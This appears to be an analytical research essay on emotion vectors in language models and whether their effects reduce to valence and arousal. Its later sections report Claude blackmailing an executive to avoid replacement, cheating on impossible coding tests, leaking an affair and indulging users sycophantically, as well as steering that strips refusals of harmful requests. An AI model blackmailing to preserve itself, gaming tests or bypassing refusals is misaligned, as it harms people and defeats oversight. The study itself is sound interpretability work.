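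The main weakness is that one person wrote all the vignettes and no independent panel checked them. If Keeman tends to convey grief through untouched objects, a probe can learn that habit. Keeman used lists of emotional words to show that the vignettes don't reveal the emotion through their wording, but those lists would also miss the associations that Barenholtz's word vectors capture. A fairer baseline would be a probe trained on the vignettes' averaged word vectors.

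*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) doubles the set to 192 vignettes, with all eight emotions in each of six shared settings, such as financial betrayal. Each vignette has a neutral twin with the same people and objects. In one vignette, a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In its twin, the fund has grown by four percent and the brother is only a co-signer.

A standard emotion classifier labeled 5.2% of the new vignettes correctly, compared with 82.5% of texts with emotion words. This confirms that the vignettes are hard for a classifier trained on Reddit comments, but it doesn't show that larger models can't categorize them. On average, the classifier assigned the vignettes only a .44 probability of being emotional at all, so it probably often labeled them "neutral", which was never correct. The paper includes no new experiments on larger models, and Keeman again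 wrote every text.

### Are situations part of the emotion?

One reply to the objection is that the concept of an emotion includes the situations in which it typically occurs. Appraisal theory supports this by tying anger to blaming others and guilt to blaming oneself. *Emotions and Appraisals in Human and AI-Generated Song Lyrics about Queer Lives* (2026) cites a 1985 study by Smith and Ellsworth in which six such judgements distinguished 15 emotions. If this is right, removing all information about the situation from the anger vector would also remove part of the concept of anger.

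*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) contrasts anger, a response to a slight against oneself, with indignation, a response to the violation of a norm. The two may be equally unpleasant and aroused, in which case a model would need information about what the feeling is directed at to represent the difference. *Too Categorical to be Human* also characterizes each emotion by how its appraisals vary from one situation to another, so averaging over situations would remove information it uses.

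The reply is convincing for abstract features of situations, but not for every detail of a typical story. Grief involves a loss but not necessarily a funeral, since people also grieve for lost careers. Anger usually involves blame, but not slammed doors. A vector that encodes loss or blame therefore captures something about emotion besides valence and arousal, while one that encodes funerals may just reflect how people write about grief.

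In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same overlap, suggesting that models may represent situations by features such as how constrained the options are, whether anyone is watching and whether the consequences are reversible. People describe situations in emotional language, so vectors built from stories labelled by emotion would pick up these features even if the model had no separate representation of emotion, and labelled stories therefore can't show whether it has one.

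One of Peiris's examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. While the model attempted an impossible proof, the reading on its "desperate" vector rose. It fell when the model settled on a trivial shortcut, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented the incorrect result. Peiris argues that, since the model had achieved nothing, these readings follow the situation, which changed from having no way forward to having one. But a person who wrongly believed the proof was finished would also feel satisfied, so the readings could reflect either emotion or the situation.

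Peiris proposes running emotion probes on episodes in which the model hid what it was doing. Anthropic had analysed these episodes only with sparse-autoencoder features. If the emotion readings stayed flat while the concealment features were active, that would show that emotion vectors miss something important, but not whether the information they do contain is about emotion or the situation.

### Holding the situation fixed

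A better test keeps the event the same and changes only the emotion. Wang and colleagues had Llama respond to each event in six emotions, using event descriptions that contained no emotion words. For each event, they then subtracted the average of the six activations from each one. This removes what the responses share, including the event, so a situation such as a funeral can't explain the differences that remain.

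However, the instruction names the emotion, so this design replaces a difference in situation with a difference in words. A linear probe separated the six emotions perfectly as early as the first layer, which suggests the instruction word has an influence. Steering with the resulting vectors, without the instruction, made the model express the intended emotion for 91% of new events. The vectors are therefore useful beyond the original prompts, but a direction that only promoted angry vocabulary might also pass this test.

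Barenholtz considers steering and graded scenarios, such as the Tylenol example, better evidence than decoding. Only the dose changes in the Tylenol example, so vocabulary can hardly explain the higher reading for "terrified". But an overdose is also more unpleasant and more arousing than a normal dose, so the result doesn't count against reducing emotion to valence and arousal. The appraisal steering by Tak and colleagues comes closer to counting against it, because the label moved between anger and guilt while the text stayed the same, though this was shown in only one small model.

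Two other works suggest useful designs but change valence along with the emotion. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) gives the example of a poor exam result, which saddens one student, who sees it as a personal failure, and makes another determined to improve. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026) is a benchmark in which one event delights one person and irritates another. A test of the reduction would need two characters with different emotions that are equally unpleasant and arousing.

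For anger and fear, two versions of a text could even contain exactly the same words:

- Ben threatened Ana. Ana is much stronger than Ben. Ana feels
- Ben threatened Ana. Ben is much stronger than Ana. Ana feels

The first text suggests anger and the second suggests fear, although human readers would need to confirm this and rate both for valence and arousal. Averaged word vectors can't distinguish the two texts because they are identical for both. A further version could keep Ben and Ana's actual strength the same and change only who Ana believes is stronger. The wording would still have to differ in some way, because a model computes the same activations from the same text.

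The possible explanations make different predictions once valence and arousal are removed:

| Test | Only vocabulary remains | Kinds of situation remain | Appraisals remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| new topics | no better than word vectors | better, if the kind of event is familiar | better |
| same words, different order | chance | above chance | above chance |
| same facts, different appraisal | no better than word vectors | no better than word vectors | better |

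Keeman's larger set already allows the first test. A researcher could erase valence and arousal as in the protocol above, train a probe to tell rage from terror in five of the six settings, and test it in the sixth, repeating this until each setting has been held out once. A classifier that uses averaged word vectors, trained and tested the same way, would be the baseline. If the probe were right 85% of the time and the baseline 60%, the gap would be nearly three standard errors with 24 vignettes for each emotion. That would be good evidence that the model represents a difference between rage and terror beyond valence, arousal and simple vocabulary. If both scored 60%, the differences that remain between emotion vectors after removing valence and arousal would seem to reflect words and situations much more than emotion.

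## Do emotion directions affect behaviour only through valence and arousal?

The part of an emotion vector outside the valence–arousal plane might encode appraisals, typical situations or just vocabulary. If emotion directions affect behaviour only through valence and arousal, this part has no effect on what a model does. The best evidence for that claim is that steering along the valence and arousal axes changes behaviours that have no obvious connection with emotion.

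### Steering refusal and sycophancy along two axes

Sun and colleagues added their fitted valence and arousal axes to Llama 3.1 8B at every layer and every token while the model wrote. They first checked the effect on 130 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe someone opening a letter, using a separate model to rate the text from 1 to 5. At the greatest strength, steering up the valence axis raised rated valence by .75, and steering down lowered it by .73. Steering up the arousal axis raised rated arousal by .50 and hardly changed valence. But steering up the valence axis also raised arousal, by .49, so an apparent effect of valence on behaviour may partly be an effect of arousal.

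They then gave the model harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench. Raising arousal made the model refuse less often, and lowering it made the model refuse more often:

| Strength along the arousal axis | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| −.30 | 93.5% |
| −.10 | 90.0% |
| 0 | 86.5% |
| +.10 | 82.5% |
| +.30 | 59.5% |

At the greatest strength, .45, raising arousal reduced refusal of harmful requests to 5%, and lowering arousal increased refusal of harmless requests from 8% to 86% on one benchmark. These figures are less informative than the table, because 29% to 71% of outputs were abnormal when arousal steering was that strong, compared with under 2% at strengths up to .20. Valence steering also changed refusal, but less consistently across benchmarks.

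The team measured sycophancy as how often the model agreed with an opinion the user had stated. On political questions, lowering arousal by .30 reduced agreement from 78% to 61%, and raising it by the same amount increased agreement to 84%. Steering toward unpleasantness reduced agreement more, to 47%. On questions about language-technology research, however, steering valence in either direction reduced agreement, from 97% to 91% in one direction and to 85% in the other.

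The two Qwen3 models needed about seven times the steering strength to produce comparable shifts. Qwen3-14B refused 95.5% of harmful requests with arousal lowered and 67.0% with it raised, and only 0.5% of the outputs at either extreme were abnormal. This is probably the clearest evidence that arousal steering does not change behaviour merely by degrading the model's output.

Nine random directions had almost no effect on refusal. Some were perpendicular to the valence–arousal plane, but this is weak evidence that only the plane matters, because most random directions carry little information about emotion. Random directions were a weak control for removal for the same reason. The result for random directions inside the plane is puzzling, because each is a mixture of valence and arousal and should change refusal unless the two effects happen to cancel.

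### Why would arousal change refusal?

Sun and colleagues propose that the effect works through vocabulary, which they call lexical mediation. Llama's refusals are formulaic. "I can't" appears in 77.1% of them and in none of its compliant answers, while 19.1% of compliant answers contain the marker "Here". If refusal words lie in the unpleasant, low-arousal region of the plane, steering away from it makes them less likely.

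A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final residual stream vector and that token's output vector. A higher score makes the token more likely. Adding a steering vector s therefore directly changes the score of a token with output vector u by s·u. The team computed the positions of 21 tokens typical of refusal or compliance on the valence and arousal axes. The refusal tokens averaged −.011 on valence and −.007 on arousal, and the compliance tokens averaged +.012 on valence and about 0 on arousal.

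These positions are consistent with the direction of the effect, but they don't explain why arousal controlled refusal more consistently than valence. The two groups differ by .023 in valence and about .007 in arousal, so a given amount of valence steering should directly shift the balance about three times as much as the same amount of arousal steering. The paper also puts the line between the two groups at 256 degrees, which would make the difference mostly one of arousal, but the reported averages give about 197 degrees. Most of arousal's effect probably comes from how later layers process the steered activation.

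The team also tested whether refusal depends on these tokens by recording the 21 tokens' scores at the start of the answer and holding them fixed for the rest. Refusal fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while fixing 21 random tokens changed nothing, which shows that refusal relies heavily on a few words. With steering at −.10, the rate was 90.0% normally and 44.0% with the scores fixed. Steering therefore raised refusal by 3.5 points in the normal model and by 18 points in the frozen one, which contradicts Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the steering effect collapses when the tokens are frozen. The comparison doesn't settle how arousal affects refusal, because the normal rate was already close to its ceiling and the frozen scores may themselves reflect the steering.

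If lexical mediation is right, it is a reason to doubt that emotion directions affect behaviour only through valence and arousal. An emotion vector is the sum of a part p in the valence-arousal plane and a remainder r, so its direct effect on a refusal word with vector u is p·u + r·u, and the second term need not be zero. The strongest known direction for controlling refusal, found by comparing harmful and harmless requests, is 86.5 degrees from the plane, so only about 0.4% of its squared length lies in the plane. Steering against this direction at a strength of .30 cut refusal of harmful requests to 2.0%, compared with 59.5% when arousal was raised. The direction isn't an emotion vector, but the remainder of an emotion vector could easily overlap with it.

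### Six whole emotion vectors

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues also report steering Llama with whole emotion vectors. The table gives Llama's own valence and arousal ratings for each emotion, its refusal rate on harmful requests after adding the vector at a strength of .10, and its agreement rate on political questions after subtracting it at .30. Without steering, the refusal rate was 86.5% and the agreement rate was 78.2%.

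| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Refusal, vector added | Agreement, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anger | −.67 | .87 | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| fear | −.70 | .80 | 90.5% | 57.2% |
| disgust | −.80 | .73 | 93.0% | 67.2% |
| sadness | −.80 | −.60 | 93.0% | 61.4% |
| excitement | .87 | .93 | 90.5% | 72.4% |
| joy | .90 | .87 | 91.5% | – |

All six emotion vectors raised refusal. This is hard to reconcile with a reduction to valence and arousal, because joy and excitement are pleasant and aroused, and arousal steering lowered refusal. Sun and colleagues attribute the results to each vector's combination of valence and arousal, but for joy and excitement both components should lower refusal, or at least not raise it.

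The team measured each of the six vectors relative to neutral comments, so the vectors also share whatever distinguishes emotional comments from neutral ones. The team subtracted this shared part before fitting the plane, but apparently not before steering. It could explain why every emotion raised refusal, and it may lie outside the plane. But if emotional comments as a group are low on the arousal axis, the plane could still account for the result. Measuring where the shared part lies would settle this.

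Anger and fear are a better test, because both vectors contain the shared part and Llama rates the two emotions almost identically. Subtracting the fear vector lowered political agreement by 21 points, while subtracting the anger vector lowered it by only 4. All the rates in that experiment are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 questions per condition. If so, the 17-point difference between the two effects is more than five standard errors.

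This is some of the most direct evidence against the behaviour claim, but the vectors may differ more on the fitted axes than Llama's word ratings suggest. They may also differ in length, which would make one a stronger intervention than the other. At a strength of .20, the gap was smaller, at 6.6 points.

### How much of Claude's preferences does valence explain?

Sofroniew and colleagues tested a wider range of emotions in their preference experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 64 activities came from eight categories, including helpful, social, neutral and unsafe ones. Being trusted with something important had an Elo score of 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

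They then measured how strongly each emotion probe responded to each activity. The "blissful" readings correlated with the Elo scores at .71, and the "hostile" readings at −.74. For the steering test, they applied steering to only half of the activities. Across 35 emotions, the change in Elo closely followed each probe's earlier correlation with preference (r = .85).

The correlation of .85 doesn't test whether valence explains the effects of steering, because it compares those effects with the probes' earlier predictions about preference, rather than with valence. Valence is still an obvious explanation, since the vectors may simply make activities seem more or less pleasant.

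A high correlation would be likely even if preference had nothing to do with valence. Suppose Claude's preference for an activity is w·x, where x is the activation for the activity and w is some direction. Adding an emotion vector e changes the preference by w·e. If e points partly along w, adding it raises preference, and its probe also tends to have higher values on preferred activities. The effect of adding a vector and its probe's association with preference therefore correlate whether w lies inside the valence–arousal plane or far outside it.

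The figure also puts only loose limits on how well valence would predict the steering effects. If the 35 emotions' valence ratings correlated at .90 with the probes' preference correlations, valence could mathematically correlate with the steering effects at anything from .54 to .995. The team also picked emotions that covered both strongly positive and strongly negative correlations, and a wide spread raises r.

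A direct test would be to regress the 35 steering effects on valence and arousal, then check whether adding dominance or emotion family improves predictions for emotions left out of the fit. I expect valence to predict the effects well. But the least-liked activities are also the harmful ones, so steering with "hostile" could lower preference because hostility is unpleasant or because it is associated with harming people.

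### Blackmail, reward hacking and sycophancy in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues found larger effects on misconduct. In the blackmail test, Claude acts as a company's email assistant. It learns that it will soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognizes the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. In the reward-hacking test, Claude is asked to write code that passes tests no honest solution can pass, so it must either admit this or cheat.

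The table shows how often Claude misbehaved. The blackmail figures come from one scenario with a steering strength of .05, and the reward-hacking figures are approximate averages over seven tasks with a strength of .10.

| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22% | – |
| toward "desperate" | 72% | 70% |
| away from "desperate" | 0% | 5% |
| toward "calm" | 0% | 10% |
| away from "calm" | 66% | 65% |

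These results fit the reduction to valence and arousal well. Desperation is unpleasant and aroused, calm is pleasant and unaroused, and steering toward "desperate" changes the rate of cheating in much the same way as steering away from "calm". The transcripts differ more. When Claude cheated after being steered toward "desperate", its reasoning could look composed, whereas steering it away from "calm" produced capital letters and outbursts. Valence and arousal might therefore be enough to predict whether Claude cheats, but not how it writes while cheating.

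The effects of other emotions are harder to explain with valence and arousal. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, from which Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that valence alone doesn't drive it. Including arousal helps explain this result only if the relationship is curved. Llama's ratings place joy and sadness 173 degrees apart around the centre of the valence-arousal plane, so if blackmail rose steadily in one direction across the plane, the two vectors should have opposite effects or almost none. Blackmail could instead peak in the unpleasant, aroused region and fall off on every side, so that both vectors lead away from the peak. The behaviour claim allows this, since it requires only that valence and arousal determine the effect.

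Differences among unpleasant, aroused emotions are harder to explain by valence and arousal. Subtracting "desperate" eliminated blackmail, but subtracting "nervous" increased it. This increase may be because Claude had fewer moral reservations without nervousness, as it sounded confident and expressed few of them in the transcripts. Dominance doesn't obviously explain the difference, because desperate and nervous people both have little control. The two emotions may still differ in valence or arousal inside Claude, so we would need to know their positions on fitted axes to interpret the results.

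Steering toward anger produced a third pattern, in which blackmail peaked at a strength of about .025 and then declined. At .10, Claude wrote with such rage that it revealed the affair to the whole company. This gave up its leverage, so it didn't count as blackmail. Strong steering away from "calm" often led to the same disclosure. Two vectors can therefore have different blackmail rates even when both lead to serious misconduct.

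In the sycophancy test, users made implausible claims, such as being able to predict the future through painting. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made Claude more likely to indulge them, and subtracting these vectors made it harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made Claude harsher but had mixed effects on sycophancy. Valence explains most of this pattern, since the three vectors that increased sycophancy all represent pleasant emotions but differ in arousal.

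The effect of "calm" in Claude is harder to reconcile with the Llama results, where lower arousal reduced sycophancy. "Calm" could still increase sycophancy in Claude if its pleasantness has a larger effect than its low arousal. But the two teams also measured different behaviours, agreeing with a political opinion and encouraging a delusion, so one set of weights for valence and arousal may not work for everything called sycophancy.

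### Choices after hidden steering

A model steered toward sadness writes sad text, which then influences its next choice, so the direct effect of steering can be hard to isolate. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser separated the two influences. An unsteered model wrote short descriptions of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then had the model process the same text again, adding a valence direction only during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off before asking which zone the model would continue in.

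The words were identical in every condition, so any effect had to come through the model's stored intermediate results (its key–value cache). The model became more likely to choose the steered zone as steering went from negative to positive. This effect was robust in five of seven open models.

Berg and Kaiser also tried three directions unrelated to emotion: indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. These were almost perpendicular to the valence direction (absolute cosines of at most .07), and the researchers added them at the same length. In the five models, they affected choice less than valence did. Some shifted choices the same way whether added or subtracted, which looks like a general aversion to being steered. Valence had the clearest effect that reversed when the direction was subtracted instead of added.

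This is good evidence that valence can influence choices without help from other features of the text, but it doesn't show that valence is the only emotional property that can. All three comparison directions were non-emotional, so they can't show whether anger and fear affect choices differently when their valence is equal. The valence direction also probably includes some arousal. Its positive passages described contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity, which are mostly calm states, while its negative ones described distress, frustration, weariness and dread, which are mostly tense.

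The tool experiment has a similar limit. Berg and Kaiser ran it only on OLMo-2-32B. The model removed full-strength negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4% to 5% for positive steering. A tense direction with neutral valence might also have prompted removal.

In their study of training, hidden valence had almost no effect on choice in the base version of OLMo-2-32B. The effect emerged mainly during preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Yet the valence directions from the base and final models had a cosine similarity above .995. Nearly the same emotion geometry can therefore affect behaviour very differently in two models, so its effect has to be tested separately in each.

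### Fear and the inspection of damaged buildings

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, aimed to separate fear from other negative emotion. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accepts images as well as text, and it judged from photographs whether buildings were safe after an earthquake. Of the 65 test buildings, 37 were unsafe. The model identified only ten of these (27.0%) and called no safe building unsafe.

Zhou built a fear direction from photographs of emotional scenes by subtracting the average activation for neutral scenes from that for fearful ones. Zhou excluded images of disasters and damaged buildings, so the direction shouldn't simply represent rubble. Adding the direction raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged to 75.7%, and subtracting it lowered the share to zero. Neither a happiness direction of the same relative strength (p = .84) nor a random direction of the same length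 as the fear direction (p = .46) had a significant effect.

Steering with the fear direction made the model more likely to call a building unsafe, but no better at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones. The model also called ten safe buildings unsafe. Zhou separated the two effects with signal detection theory, which estimates how well an observer distinguishes two cases (d′) and how much evidence the observer needs before reporting danger (c). Steering lowered c from 1.35 to −.16 and d′ from 1.52 to 1.03.

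Zhou intended to compare fear with sadness, which was expected to be equally unpleasant but lower in arousal. The comparison failed for two reasons. At every positive strength tested, the sadness direction made the model label at least 98.6% of the emotional photographs "sadness", leaving no usable strength for the building task. The photographs also didn't differ in arousal as planned. On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated the sad ones slightly higher in arousal than the fearful ones (3.75 versus 3.41). Their valence ratings were also similar, at −2.16 and −1.82 on a scale from −3 to +3.

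The results therefore show that not just any emotion has this effect, but a general direction for unpleasantness might work as well as fear. The two emotions meant to differ in arousal turned out to be closely matched, which could have helped test whether emotions act only through valence and arousal. If they had affected building judgements differently, that would have been evidence that something else matters too.

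Anger would be an even better comparison. Zhou cites the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner, who found that fear makes people more cautious, whereas anger, like happiness, makes them more willing to take risks. If an anger direction made the model less likely to call buildings unsafe, valence and arousal could hardly explain why its effect differed from that of fear.

Zhou's results also show why recognizing an emotion and acting on it need separate tests. Disabling 256 neurons selected for their response to fear reduced recognition of fearful photographs by 12.9 points, with almost no effect on recognition of other emotions. But disabling or amplifying the same neurons hardly changed the building judgements. The neurons that help the model recognize fear may therefore not be what makes it cautious, and its caution could still come from something as general as unpleasantness.

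### Splitting an emotion vector in two

A direct test would be to split an emotion vector e into the part that lies in the valence-arousal plane and the remainder, then steer with e and each part in turn and measure the same behaviour each time. If the valence and arousal directions V and A are perpendicular and have length 1, the part in the plane is p = (e·V)V + (e·A)A and the remainder is r = e − p. None of the steering studies above reports this experiment. The pain and appraisal experiments come closest, because they used directions from which the researchers had removed some or all of the measured unpleasantness, but neither held both valence and arousal constant.

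The experiment needs to steer with p and r twice, once at their original lengths and once with both scaled to length 1. Steering at the original lengths shows how much each part contributes to the effect of the whole vector. Scaling both to length 1 shows which has more effect for its length, but it can strengthen one part more than the other. If 41% of a vector's squared length lies in the plane, as for the average Claude vector and its first two components, a vector of length 1 has a p of length .64 and an r of length .77. Scaling both to length 1 then strengthens p by 56% and r by only 30%.

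As in the removal tests, ordinary random directions are not a strict enough control, so the experiment also needs random combinations of many emotions' remainders. If the remainder of "desperate" increases blackmail no more than these combinations do, the effect isn't specific to desperation.

For anger and fear, a variation removes any difference in valence and arousal. The researcher averages the two emotions' p vectors to get a common part, p̄, and steers with

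p̄ + r(anger) and p̄ + r(fear)

The two vectors now have the same valence and arousal. If emotion directions affect behaviour only through these two dimensions, the vectors should have the same effect on blackmail, refusal or building inspections. If one makes the model reckless and the other cautious, the parts of the vectors outside the valence-arousal plane also affect behaviour. Adding dominance to the part they share would then test whether three dimensions are enough.

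A difference in behaviour between steering with r(fear) and r(anger) would count against the reduction only if the valence-arousal plane is accurate. As with removal, an error in the valence or arousal direction leaves some of that property in r, and curved effects may remain too. Later layers could also recover valence from features in r, such as words associated with loss. The researcher should therefore rate the steered text for valence and arousal, and check new probes at later layers. If r(fear) makes the text more unpleasant than r(anger) does, the difference in behaviour may still come from valence.

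A small experiment could refute the reduction by finding a large effect of the remainder, but a finding of no difference would give the reduction much support only if the experiment were large. With 50 runs per condition, blackmail rates of 50% and 60% are hard to distinguish. Detecting this difference 80% of the time takes about 390 runs per condition.
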